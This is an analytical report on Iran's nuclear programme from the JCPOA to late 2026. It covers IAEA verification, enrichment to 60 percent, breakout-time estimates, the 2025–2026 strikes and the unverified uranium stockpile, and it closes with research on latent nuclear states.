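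The deal's supporters had a fairly strong answer to this. A secret enrichment plant needs centrifuges and uranium, and the IAEA was monitoring the production of both. Iran's small stock of enriched uranium also helped. Diverting all of it to a hidden plant with a capacity of 1,000 SWU a year would save only about 11 months of the five years or more the plant would otherwise need, and inspectors would notice the diversion.

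Under the deal, Iran could delay inspectors at a suspected site for 24 days. The Kalaye workshop suggests that this was too little time to remove all traces of work with uranium, despite some critics' fears. Iran at first refused to let inspectors take samples there, and they could not do so until August 2003, several months after their request. They still found particles of highly enriched uranium. Tests of ordinary explosives or computer work on a warhead would leave no such particles, so the deal offered much less protection against weapons design than against secret enrichment.

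### Compliance up to May 2018

The IAEA confirmed on 16 January 2016 that Iran had made the required cuts, and the earlier Security Council resolutions lapsed. In its regular reports after that, the agency found Iran within the main nuclear limits. The Iran Primer gives uranium stocks of 101.7 kg in February 2017, 79.8 kg in June and 96.7 kg in November. Iran twice exceeded its limit of 130 tonnes of heavy water, by 0.9 tonnes and then by 0.1. After the first excess it shipped out 20 tonnes, and after the second it told the IAEA it would export more. In early 2017 Iran reportedly came close to the uranium limit, until officials reclassified a large amount stuck in pipes as unrecoverable.

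The evidence on secret work was weaker. The reports did not give details on every restriction, and the June 2017 report did not explain how the IAEA was checking the ban on certain weapons-related activities. In September 2017 Yukiya Amano, ElBaradei's successor, said that inspectors had verified that Iran had not diverted declared material but were still evaluating whether it had any undeclared material or activities. The inspectors had found no violation of the enrichment limits.

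President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States would leave the deal and restore its sanctions. Amano said the next day that Iran was implementing its nuclear commitments, and a report on 24 May found that it still was. But Iran had accepted the limits in exchange for sanctions relief, and had stated in paragraph 26 of the JCPOA that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop observing the limits "in whole or in part".

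## 2019–June 2025: Iran enriches to 60 percent under inspection

Iran kept to the JCPOA's main limits for a year after the American withdrawal. On 8 May 2019 President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would start dropping some of them, and cited paragraph 26. By 13 June 2025, when Israel attacked its nuclear sites, Iran had about 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. IAEA inspectors had already checked more than nine-tenths of it.

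### From 3.67 percent to 60

The IAEA reports to its Board on Iran every quarter. According to its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), Iran's stock of enriched uranium passed the nuclear deal's 300 kg limit by 1 July 2019, and Iran enriched beyond the 3.67 percent limit a week later. In September it began collecting enriched uranium from advanced centrifuges, which the deal allowed only for research, and by November it was enriching at Fordow again. The Iran Primer puts the stock at 2,443 kg in November 2020, all of it still low-enriched but about 12 times the limit.

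In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the country to produce 120 kg of uranium enriched to 20 percent each year. Engineers at Fordow began production in early January 2021, and by mid-June the government said they had made 108 kg. On 11 April an explosion hit the Natanz site. Iran called it sabotage and told the IAEA two days later that it would enrich to 60 percent. It began doing so on 17 April in the pilot plant at Natanz, and by its own count made 6.5 kg of 60 percent uranium in the first two months.

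In November 2022 Iran also started enriching uranium to 60 percent at Fordow, which roughly doubled its output of that material. On 5 December 2024 it began feeding uranium enriched to 20 percent, instead of 5 percent, into the two Fordow cascades that made the 60 percent product. Fordow's output rose to more than 34 kg a month, a much larger increase than in 2022, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

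The separative work formula explains the jump. Making 1 kg of 60 percent uranium takes about 17 separative work units (SWU) from 5 percent feed, with tails at 2 percent, but about 4 SWU from 20 percent feed, with tails at 5 percent. The same machines could therefore make about four times as much from 20 percent feed. But that feed came from earlier enrichment, and Iran's stock of it fell from 606.8 kg in February 2025 to 184.1 kg in June. At that rate the stock would have run out in about two months. On 12 June Iran told the IAEA that it intended to make more 20 percent uranium in the other half of the plant.

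| Date | All enriched uranium | Enriched to 60 percent | Significant quantities at 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 2,443 kg | None | 0 |
| October 2022 | 3,674 kg | 62.3 kg | 1.5 |
| February 2023 | 3,761 kg | 87.5 kg | 2.1 |
| May 2023 | 4,745 kg | 114.1 kg | 2.7 |
| 8 February 2025 | 8,294 kg | 274.8 kg | 6.6 |
| 17 May 2025 | 9,248 kg | 408.6 kg | 9.8 |
| 13 June 2025 | 9,875 kg | 440.9 kg | 10.6 |

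The last column divides the uranium-235 in the 60 percent stock by 25 kg. The 440.9 kg of uranium contained about 264.5 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. Further enrichment would leave some of that uranium-235 in the tails. With tails at 20 percent, each significant quantity of 90 percent uranium takes 48.6 kg of feed, so the stock would yield nine significant quantities. Tails at 5 percent would raise the yield to ten but require more enrichment work. By the spring of 2025 Iran was adding almost one significant quantity a month.

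The figure for 13 June is an estimate, which the IAEA said in September 2025 it had based on information from Iran, inspections up to 12 June and the plants' past performance. The estimate is probably close, because only about 32 kg of the total dates from after the May report. Inspectors had checked every cylinder of 60 percent product when the operators detached it from the cascades. Their figure for low-enriched uranium was less exact, because after February 2021 they could no longer measure what was still inside the machines.

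### How the breakout estimates fell

American officials had estimated Iran's breakout time under the JCPOA at at least a year. Estimates fell to months and then to days as Iran's uranium stock grew. The Congressional Research Service has collected the main official estimates. The Institute for Science and International Security, an independent group, estimated 12 days in September 2023, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (2023).

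| Date | Iran's programme at the time | Breakout estimate | Made by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | Within the JCPOA limits | At least 12 months | US officials |
| September 2020 | 2,105 kg of low-enriched uranium | 3–4 months | Reported by The Iran Primer |
| March 2022 | 60 percent production at Natanz | As little as one week | A State Department official |
| March 2023 | About 90 kg at 60 percent | 10–15 days | General Milley |
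| September 2023 | Over 100 kg at 60 percent | 12 days | Institute for Science and International Security |
| May 2025 | About 400 kg at 60 percent | Probably less than one week | Defense Intelligence Agency |

The year-long estimate is based on the assumption that Iran would use its declared plants. The institute assumed that Iran would feed 40 kg of its 60 percent uranium into three or four advanced cascades. Milley and the State Department official each gave a single figure. They probably made different assumptions, because Milley's figure is longer even though Iran had more uranium when he gave it.

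A rough check against 2025 production figures shows that the estimates of 10 to 15 days and of less than a week are both reasonable. Between 8 February and 16 May, two cascades at Fordow, with about 350 IR-6 centrifuges in total, made some 113 kg of 60 percent uranium from 20 percent feed. By the formula, that is about 460 SWU in 98 days. Turning 60 percent uranium into one significant quantity at 90 percent takes about 62 SWU, so the same machines could do it in about 13 days. Fordow was also running five IR-6 cascades to make 5 percent uranium. All seven cascades together would need about four days, plus the time to reconnect them. The estimates may differ mainly in how many machines Iran would use.

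Once Iran had a few dozen kilograms of 60 percent uranium, a larger stock increased the number of bombs it could make but did little to shorten the time to the first one. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) estimated that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for almost eight weapons in one month and twelve in three. It assumed 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium per weapon, slightly less than the IAEA's significant quantity. In November 2024 the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence said that Iran's whole stock, if enriched further, would be enough for more than a dozen weapons.

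A usable weapon would have taken longer. The earlier estimate was about a year, but according to the Miami Herald, US intelligence agencies had concluded before the June 2025 war that Iran could probably produce the uranium and build a bomb in three to six months.

The official estimates are also a poor guide to what Iran could do at a secret plant, the route that US agencies had long thought it would choose. The Congressional Research Service concludes that breakout time does not accurately measure Iran's ability to make nuclear weapons. In 2021 a State Department official called it a useful metric for the negotiations and a help in "selling" the deal politically. Breakout time is still a fair measure of how much warning governments would have if Iran used its known plants.

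Shipping out Iran's uranium and dismantling its new centrifuges would not have restored all of the lost breakout time. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* says the experience Iran gained from producing 60 percent uranium and making wider use of advanced centrifuges might rule out a return to a one-year breakout time. State Department officials agreed that the breakout time would have been less than a year even after a full return to the JCPOA. In 2015 the negotiators had assumed that Iran would break out with IR-1s, the centrifuges it knew best, and that assumption no longer held.

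### What inspectors caught at Fordow

By 2025 the IAEA's one-month detection goal for highly enriched uranium was several times longer than Iran's estimated breakout time. If inspectors had visited only as often as that goal required, Iran could have produced one or more significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium between visits.

In practice inspectors went to Fordow much more often. They checked the inventory of nuclear material every month and also made unannounced inspections with no more than two hours' notice. After Iran started producing uranium enriched to 60 percent there in November 2022, the agency told Iran that it would inspect the plant more often and more intensively.

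On 16 January 2023, a few hours after one of these inspections, operators changed how the two 60 percent cascades were connected without telling the IAEA. Inspectors found the change on their next unannounced visit, on 21 January. Iran was still feeding in 5 percent uranium and declaring a 60 percent product, but the layout was substantially different from the one it had declared. In a special report of 1 February, the IAEA said the failure to give notice was inconsistent with Article 45 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which requires Iran to report such changes early enough for inspectors to adjust their procedures.

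The next day, 22 January, inspectors took environmental samples at the point where operators draw off the product. The laboratory found particles enriched to as much as 83.7 percent, close to weapons grade. Iran blamed "unintended fluctuations" during the start of the process in November or the replacement of a feed cylinder. This was possible, since enrichment in a cascade can rise briefly when the gas flow changes. In 2021 inspectors had found uranium at 63 percent in Iran and accepted that as a normal fluctuation, but a rise to almost 84 percent would look suspicious to them, according to experts quoted in Gulf News' *Uranium particles enriched to 83.7% found in Iran's underground Fordo nuclear site*.

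The main question was whether Iran had collected any of this uranium. On 26 February inspectors sampled the cylinder that had received all of Fordow's 60 percent product since November and found that its contents were enriched to no more than 60 percent. Iran then handed over operating data, which the IAEA compared with its own results. On 30 March the IAEA told Iran that the information was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation and that the agency had no further questions at that stage. It had found no sign that Iran was accumulating uranium above 60 percent. This is good evidence against a secret production run, but it does not rule out a brief test of whether the cascades could enrich uranium to a higher level.

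The IAEA responded by increasing inspections. In February Iran agreed to a further increase in visits to Fordow. Kerr writes that after a joint statement in March, the agency added instruments at Fordow and the Natanz pilot plant to monitor the product's enrichment level. The agency had no legal ground to ask Iran to enrich less, and it objected to the particles because they did not match what Iran had declared.

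The IAEA cited the episode as proof that it could detect changes in time. Five days is fast, but whether it is fast enough depends on the breakout time. If breakout took 10 to 15 days, as Milley estimated, an Iranian dash that began on 16 January would have been one-third to one-half complete when inspectors arrived. The Board received the written report on 1 February, 16 days after the change, by which time Iran could have finished. In an emergency the Director General would presumably have warned governments at once, leaving them 5 to 10 days to act. If breakout took less than a week, as estimated in 2025, they would have had no more than two days.

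### What the IAEA could no longer see

Inspectors were visiting the enrichment plants more often but losing sight of much of the rest of the programme. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped implementing the Additional Protocol and the JCPOA's extra monitoring. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Chief Sounds Alarm on Iran Nuclear Progress* describes this as part of an effort to push the United States back into the deal. Zarif, by then Iran's foreign minister, said Iran could reverse the step if Washington lifted sanctions.

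Without the Additional Protocol, Iran no longer had to send updated declarations about its wider nuclear activities, and inspectors lost the protocol's right to visit other sites. The agency also stopped receiving information on Iran's production of centrifuge rotors and uranium ore concentrate. At first its cameras kept recording, and Iran kept the footage in case the United States rejoined the deal. In June 2022 the Board passed a resolution criticising Iran for insufficient cooperation, and Iran had the agency remove 27 cameras and its remaining JCPOA instruments. The agency reinstalled some cameras at centrifuge workshops in Isfahan in May 2023, but it still had no access to the footage.

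After June 2022 nobody outside Iran could say with confidence how many centrifuges it had. The IAEA warned in 2023 that it could not rule out that centrifuge production had been "significantly higher" than it had seen before. By 2025 it had concluded that it could never fully reconstruct the record.

This made the 60 percent stock more dangerous. At the rate the Fordow machines achieved in 2025, a hidden plant with only about 200 IR-6 centrifuges could have turned 60 percent uranium into a significant quantity of weapons-grade material in less than a month. Inspectors would probably have noticed that declared uranium was missing, but they might not have known where it had gone.

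Iran also stopped applying modified Code 3.1, which requires early notice of new plants. It had accepted the rule in 2003 and had already dropped it once, in 2007. Legally, this was more serious than dropping the unratified Additional Protocol, because Iran had no right to abandon the code on its own. In 2022, Iran said it had no plan to build a new plant in the near future.

On 12 June 2025 Iran announced that it intended to establish a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and that inspectors could examine the design information there. The IAEA arranged to visit on 13 June but cancelled when the attacks began that day. Under the modified code, Iran should have told the agency about the plant when it decided to build it.

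### Whether 60 percent broke any rule

Sixty percent was far above the JCPOA's limit of 3.67 percent, but it breached the agreement only if the limit still bound Iran. Iran claimed that it was entitled to reduce its compliance under paragraph 26, which covered renewed sanctions, and paragraph 36, which set out a dispute procedure that Iran said it had exhausted. Britain, France and Germany said in November 2020 that they did not accept this claim. But Kerr quotes a US government statement that Iran could stop performing its commitments once the United States had reimposed sanctions. The text of paragraph 26 favors Iran's position, though it did not make Iran's response wise.

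Enriching to 60 percent did not breach the safeguards agreement, as long as Iran declared the material and let inspectors check it. The unannounced cascade change in January 2023 was inconsistent with the agreement, but the same change would also have been inconsistent at a plant enriching uranium to 5 percent. The Security Council's demands against enrichment were not in force at the time. They had lapsed in January 2016 and returned only in September 2025, after the war.

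The NPT is harder to apply, because the meaning of "manufacture" in Article II may depend on purpose. In his 1968 testimony, William Foster accepted enrichment that was under safeguards and connected with a peaceful programme. Iran's declared plants were under safeguards, but critics argue that its enrichment to 60 percent did not serve a peaceful programme, because uranium at that level had no credible civilian use in Iran. Israel said that the level had "no civilian justification whatsoever", according to Euronews (2025).

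The IAEA's figures largely support the critics. By May 2025 Iran had put only 1.6 kg of its 60 percent uranium into targets, which are pieces of uranium that a research reactor irradiates, usually to make medical isotopes. Another 0.4 kg was scrap. These amounts had not changed since early 2023, while the stock of 60 percent gas more than quadrupled. Iran's only nuclear power plant runs on low-enriched fuel from Russia, and the Tehran Research Reactor uses fuel enriched to 20 percent. Some types of naval reactor use highly enriched uranium, and Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it had decided to build naval reactors, but it had not built any.

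Iranian officials mostly did not defend the uranium as fuel. Iran repeated that the NPT did not prohibit 60 percent enrichment, and it argued in a reply circulated by the IAEA in 2025 that inspectors were fully monitoring both the enrichment and the stock. Gharibabadi pointed out that 493 of the IAEA's 682 inspections in a group of 32 states had taken place in Iran. According to UNB, he concluded that there was "no cause for concern" while the agency was watching. That does not follow, because monitoring did not lengthen Iran's breakout time.

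Iran's reasons for each increase were political. Rouhani tied the first steps to American sanctions, and Iran announced 60 percent enrichment two days after the explosion at Natanz. Rauf (2025), a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, writes in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* that the December 2024 increase was retaliation for a critical Board resolution the month before. This pattern suggests that Iran was using its enriched uranium to pressure other governments. The pressure worked only because the uranium was close to weapons grade, so Iran was already getting some benefit from latency without building a bomb.

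That is evidence of hedging, but it does not prove that Iran was manufacturing a weapon. American intelligence agencies still assessed in 2025 that Iran's leader had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Grossi said in March 2026 that his agency had never had information indicating a structured programme to build a bomb. Iran was probably outside the NPT's protection by 2025 under the stricter reading of the treaty, which requires enrichment to have a credible peaceful purpose, but not under the reading that Iran and many other states prefer.

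### The Board's finding of June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement for the second time; the first was in 2005. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions. The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025, operative para. 3), bases the finding on Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations.

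Inspectors had found particles of processed uranium at undeclared sites in Iran. The agency concluded that three of the sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, had been part of a secret, structured programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had kept material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018, then moved it to a place the agency could not identify. Inspectors also could not account for some uranium from metal-making experiments between 1995 and 2000. They could not tell whether Iran had used it up, mixed it into declared stocks or kept it outside safeguards.

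Iran maintained that it had declared everything, and in 2025 it suggested that saboteurs had contaminated the sites. The Board did not accept this. Under the article of Iran's agreement that corresponds to paragraph 19 of the model text, the Board also found that the IAEA could not verify non-diversion. As in 2005, it said the lack of assurance that the programme was peaceful raised questions for the Security Council.

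The resolution mentions highly enriched uranium once, in the preamble, where the Board noted Grossi's "serious concern" about how fast Iran was accumulating it, and that no other state without nuclear weapons was producing it. The growing stock probably made some governments more willing to vote for the resolution, but the Board did not list the stock's size or enrichment level among Iran's failures.

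The Board had good reason to take the old, missing uranium seriously. If Iran had hidden material and equipment for 20 years, its current declarations might also be incomplete, and an accurate count of the 60 percent stock would not rule that out. Still, the uranium behind the Board's finding of a breach came from a programme that had ended two decades earlier, and its quantity was unknown. The declared stock was enough for about ten bombs after a few more weeks of enrichment.

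The Board told Iran to explain the particles, say where the missing material and equipment were, and give inspectors the documents, access and samples they needed. It also reminded Iran of its duty to report new plants early. Iran could have met these demands and still kept all its uranium enriched to 60 percent.

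## June 2025–December 2026: War, lost access and an unverified stockpile

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began and had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of the month. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the attacks affected seven declared plants that held nuclear material, including all three working enrichment plants. Another 13 declared facilities were not damaged.

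Rauf reports that as the strikes began, Iran told the agency it had taken "special measures" to protect its equipment and material and would explain them in due time. By late 2026, Iran still had not told inspectors where the uranium was.

On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA until the Supreme National Security Council decided certain conditions had been met. The IAEA replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. At the end of July it reminded Iran of the one-month detection goal for highly enriched uranium, which meant a check of the 60 percent stock was already overdue.

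Iran then let inspectors back into part of its programme. They returned to the Bushehr power reactor in late August, and on 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites. On 20 November the Board asked for a full account of Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. Even so, by late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant in early construction. But Iran was keeping them out of the bombed sites, where they had last seen nearly all of its enriched uranium.

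### The Security Council forbids enrichment again

In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used snapback, the JCPOA's procedure for restoring sanctions. A resolution to continue sanctions relief failed in the Security Council, and six older resolutions applied again from 28 September. These require Iran to suspend all enrichment, including research, along with reprocessing and heavy-water work. They also ask the IAEA to verify the suspension, but when they took effect again, its inspectors could not enter any enrichment plant.

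Iran, Russia and China dispute that the resolutions are back in force. Before the vote, Russia's representative said there were "no legal or political or procedural reasons" to use snapback and called the three European governments "chronic violators", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Iran calls the result "null and void". It also argues that Resolution 2231, which endorsed the nuclear deal, expired on 18 October 2025. The resolution's text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), sets an end date ten years after the deal's Adoption Day. But a valid snapback three weeks earlier would have cancelled that expiry clause, so Iran's expiry argument holds only if the snapback was invalid.

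The Europeans probably have the better procedural case, since a participant could trigger the mechanism by alleging serious violations, without the agreement of the rest of the Council. Russia's complaint is stronger on fairness, because the United States had abandoned the deal first.

### A second war and a memorandum

The United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi advising on verification. Technical talks were due in Vienna the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. They mostly targeted commanders, air defences and missile sites, but the IAEA saw in satellite images that the entrance buildings of the main Natanz enrichment plant had been damaged. It also saw damage about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor.

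In mid-June the two governments signed a 14-point memorandum of understanding, which opened 60 days of talks on a fuller agreement. American officials read journalists a draft that, according to the AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and for the United States to waive sanctions without permanently ending them.

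Dilution would have limited Iran's latency in a way that its safeguards agreement does not. Blending 440.9 kg of 60 percent uranium down to 5 percent takes about 5,650 kg of natural uranium. Iran would then need about 1,200 SWU, instead of 62, to make one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium. But someone would first have to find and measure the 60 percent uranium, and the two sides disagreed about inspections within days. On 22 June, AFP's *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US* (2026) reported the US claim that Iran had agreed to let inspectors return. The next day Iran ruled out visits to the bombed sites. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) quoted Gharibabadi, by then deputy foreign minister, as saying these would have to wait for a final agreement and "practical steps" to lift sanctions. The 60 days passed without a final agreement.

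On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto any action by the Council. The IAEA's Statute requires such a report after a finding of non-compliance, but to give Iran more time the Board had delayed it for 15 months, far longer than a breakout from uranium enriched to 60 percent would take.

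### The position at the end of 2026

The IAEA's next report, dated 13 November, changed little. Since the second war began, inspectors had visited only Bushehr, most recently on 12–15 September. The one site they can check is among the least worrying, because its reactor runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent.

| | 13 June 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 60 percent | 440.9 kg, of which inspectors had checked 432.9 kg | Unknown |
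| Natanz and Fordow enrichment plants | Working and under inspection | Destroyed or badly damaged, not inspected since the strikes |
| Isfahan enrichment plant | Declared the day before | Never visited |
| Centrifuges | More than 20,000 installed; others possibly in storage | Unknown |

News reports still often give Iran's stock as 440.9 kg, the pre-war estimate. Murphy reports that the IAEA believes more than 200 kg remains at one site. Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and in February the agency noticed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) lists other possible locations, including Fordow, an older tunnel at Natanz and a newer site at nearby Pickaxe Mountain.

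The IAEA also does not know the exact location of the Isfahan enrichment plant or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel network at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). If they are right and the plant has working centrifuges, Iran might be able to enrich its stockpile further without bringing it outside, where satellites could see it.

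Iran says it cannot resume normal inspections under threat of attack. AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) quotes Iran's complaint about "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by President Trump, particularly against nuclear facilities. Iran also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and asked for assurance that the IAEA would keep what it learned confidential. It has argued that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime, but insists it will resume its obligations when conditions allow.

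The United States, Britain, France and Germany want a full account of Iran's uranium, access to every site and a verified halt to enrichment. Their joint statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (UK government, 2026), said that safeguards obligations "are not negotiable" and that no technical or safety problem was keeping inspectors out.

The Western governments have the stronger legal case, because nothing in the agreement lets a state suspend it when it feels threatened. But Iran has a practical reason to refuse. An honest inventory would show which tunnels hold the surviving uranium, and inspectors would have to report it to a Board whose members include governments that might bomb those tunnels. Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) reported that in November Trump was considering more strikes. Iran may also find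 the uncertainty useful, since an enemy that does not know how much uranium survived has to plan as if all of it did.

An agreement looked distant by December. Araghchi said he saw "no need to meet with the Americans at this stage", and Trump said the United States did not need a deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Iran's security chief had repeated that the enriched uranium would not leave the country.

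### Why restarting the cameras would not be enough

Continuity of knowledge, the assurance that nobody has opened or moved a cylinder since inspectors measured it, depends on an unbroken record from seals and cameras. If the agency restarted a camera at Isfahan, it would record only what happened from then on. The agency still would not know whether someone had removed a cylinder in the autumn of 2025 or replaced its contents with natural uranium.

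A small gap in the record matters when the material is this concentrated. Rauf estimates that all the uranium enriched to 60 percent would fit in 16 or more cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 centimetres across. If there were 16, each would hold about 28 kg of uranium, and two would contain more than one significant quantity.

To restore their knowledge, inspectors would have to draw up a new material balance. They have a good figure for the opening inventory, because their records from just before the war include a count of tagged cylinders by quantity and enrichment. Iran would have to declare what it has produced, lost or removed since then. Inspectors would then check what is left by weighing each cylinder, comparing its tag and seal with the old records, and measuring its enrichment to rule out substitution. If every cylinder were found intact, this could be fairly quick once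 they had access.

Uranium from burst cylinders would be much harder to account for. Crews would have to clear unexploded bombs and toxic uranium compounds from the ruins before anyone could recover the material and sort it by enrichment, and some of it may have dispersed. If 100 kg of the 60 percent enriched uranium leaked, and sampling the debris could establish the amount only with a standard error of 20 percent, the error would be 12 kg of uranium-235. By the usual rule of 3.3 standard errors, inspectors could reliably detect a diversion only if it exceeded about 40 kg of uranium-235, or 1.6 significant quantities. Iran could therefore be unable to prove its losses even if it reported them truthfully.

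The inspectors would also need to search for a hidden enrichment plant. For that, they would want access under the Additional Protocol and the centrifuge production records that Iran has withheld since 2021. Even accounting for all the declared uranium would not show how many centrifuges Iran had built in the meantime.

### Whether force did what safeguards could not

President Trump said in November 2026 that he would bomb Iran again because "long term, it's the only answer". Andrea Stricker makes a longer version of the argument in *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington institute that favours strong pressure on Iran. Stricker writes that the strikes prevented Iran from obtaining nuclear weapons and destroyed much of its capacity to enrich uranium and build a bomb.

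The claim about capacity is well supported. The strikes wrecked the three working enrichment plants, and Rauf adds that satellite images show damage to a centrifuge factory and destruction at sites that made uranium metal and prepared uranium for enrichment. Inspections alone would not have removed any of the plants' centrifuges. Iran's breakout time at its known plants was probably less than a week before the strikes, and afterward Iran could not use those plants.

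It is harder to show that the strikes prevented a weapon. American intelligence agencies did not think Iran had decided to build one. The remaining uranium also needs so little further enrichment that a small hidden plant, with about 1 percent of the centrifuges installed before the war, could finish enriching it. If 200 kg survives, it is enough for four bombs and contains about 16 times as much uranium-235 as the whole stock the JCPOA allowed.

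Iran may not be able to reach that uranium. Stricker writes that Iran is not thought to have recovered any of it, and that American forces are watching the sites. Digging out a collapsed tunnel would take time and probably show up in satellite images. For now, rubble and the threat of another attack may restrain Iran more than any agreement does. But the threat has to be kept up indefinitely, and a second war came only eight months after the first. Bombing also did not remove what Iranian engineers know about centrifuges, and former senior officials have said repeatedly that Iran has every capability it needs to make a weapon.

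The strikes also made it impossible to say how far Iran is from a bomb. A breakout estimate requires the size of the uranium stock and the number of working centrifuges, and nobody can now verify either. Iran had reduced both under the JCPOA, while inspectors monitored.

### Whether the war shows that safeguards failed

On 12 June 2025, safeguards were working as a check on declared uranium. Inspectors had measured the uranium stockpile that alarmed Israel and reported its growth to the Board every quarter. They had found the unannounced change at Fordow within five days. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* summarises the agency's findings from two weeks before the war as clear evidence of past violations and no evidence of a current illicit programme.

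They were much less successful with undeclared material. After more than 20 years of investigation, the IAEA still could not say where some old uranium and equipment had gone. It could no longer track centrifuge production, and it learned of the Isfahan plant one day before the war. Critics who say safeguards failed could fairly cite any of these. Iran's refusal to cooperate caused most of these problems, but inspectors are supposed to deal with uncooperative states.

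Iran came within days of having enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb by using uranium that it had declared, and the IAEA had no authority to stop it. Governments had more than four years of warning after Iran began enriching to 60 percent. They tried negotiation and sanctions, and the IAEA's Board found Iran non-compliant only a day before the first bombs fell.

### What other governments may conclude

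A state that accepts inspection tells the IAEA where its plants are and what they contain. If an enemy may bomb those plants despite the inspections, the state has a reason to declare less. The IAEA's member states have long recognised this danger, and their General Conference resolved that an armed attack on nuclear facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes" violates the UN Charter and the agency's Statute. An attacker can always deny that the purposes were peaceful, however. During the June 2025 attacks, Grossi warned that the conflict "risks collapsing the global nuclear non-proliferation regime".

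The main evidence for this effect so far is Iran's own behaviour, but Iran had been restricting inspectors since 2021. No other state has yet clearly cut back inspections because of the attacks. Votes on the Board point slightly the other way, with 19 members supporting the resolution against Iran in June 2025, 21 in June 2026 and 23 that September. Part of the membership changes each year, so the comparison is rough. Voting for inspections in Iran is also easier than accepting them at home while expecting an attack.

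The effect would be most likely in a state that has a powerful enemy and plans a new enrichment plant. Modified Code 3.1 requires early notice of such plants, and Iran gave notice about Isfahan a day before the bombing. Israel had surely planned the attack long before, but such a state's government might still prefer to keep its next plant secret.

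## 2002–2026: What studies of latent states have found

Iran is one of 33 states that have had a plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium at some time since the 1940s, according to the political scientist Fuhrmann (2024). Only ten states have built nuclear weapons. Safeguards do nothing about latency, and how much that matters depends on whether latency leads to weapons or provokes attacks.

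Research on latent states grew out of the question of why the dozens of nuclear-armed states that many people expected in the 1960s had never appeared. Levite took up this question in *Never Say Never Again* (2002) and argued that part of the answer was that some governments had settled for "nuclear hedging". He gave the United States most of the credit for a political climate that encouraged such restraint, and warned that some of these states might still change their minds. In *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* (2019), Levite was still asking why so few of the states suspected of seeking the bomb had acquired it.

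### Counting latent states

To test the effects of latency, researchers first had to decide which states had it, and their early lists were poor. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, traced most of these lists to a 1984 book by Stephen Meyer, who used ten economic and technical indicators. Meyer could not directly measure how many explosives and electronics specialists a country had, so he looked at whether it made cars, or assembled cars and also made radios and televisions. He found 34 capable states in 1982. Richard Stoll updated the list on the assumption that any country could buy uranium, and found 48 in 1992. A later index by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke rated Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea in 2001, five years before North Korea's first nuclear test.

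Sagan explained that these indicators measure whether a country could eventually support a weapons programme by itself, not how soon it could have a bomb. That depends mainly on whether it can make plutonium or highly enriched uranium. He also found that many writers had misread ElBaradei's 2006 warning about 20 or 30 "virtual" weapon states as a count of countries that already had their own fuel plants. ElBaradei was describing a future in which more countries had built them.

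Even a good list of a state's nuclear plants is not enough to predict how long it would take to build a weapon. Sagan cites a 2005 study by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in which 18 countries had taken an interest in centrifuges and seven had produced material with them, after an average of 14 years. Politics also affects the pace. In the 1960s President Nasser gave Egypt's weapons programme little money, partly because the man running it was an ally of his chief rival. Sagan concluded that no single measure of latency would work for every state.

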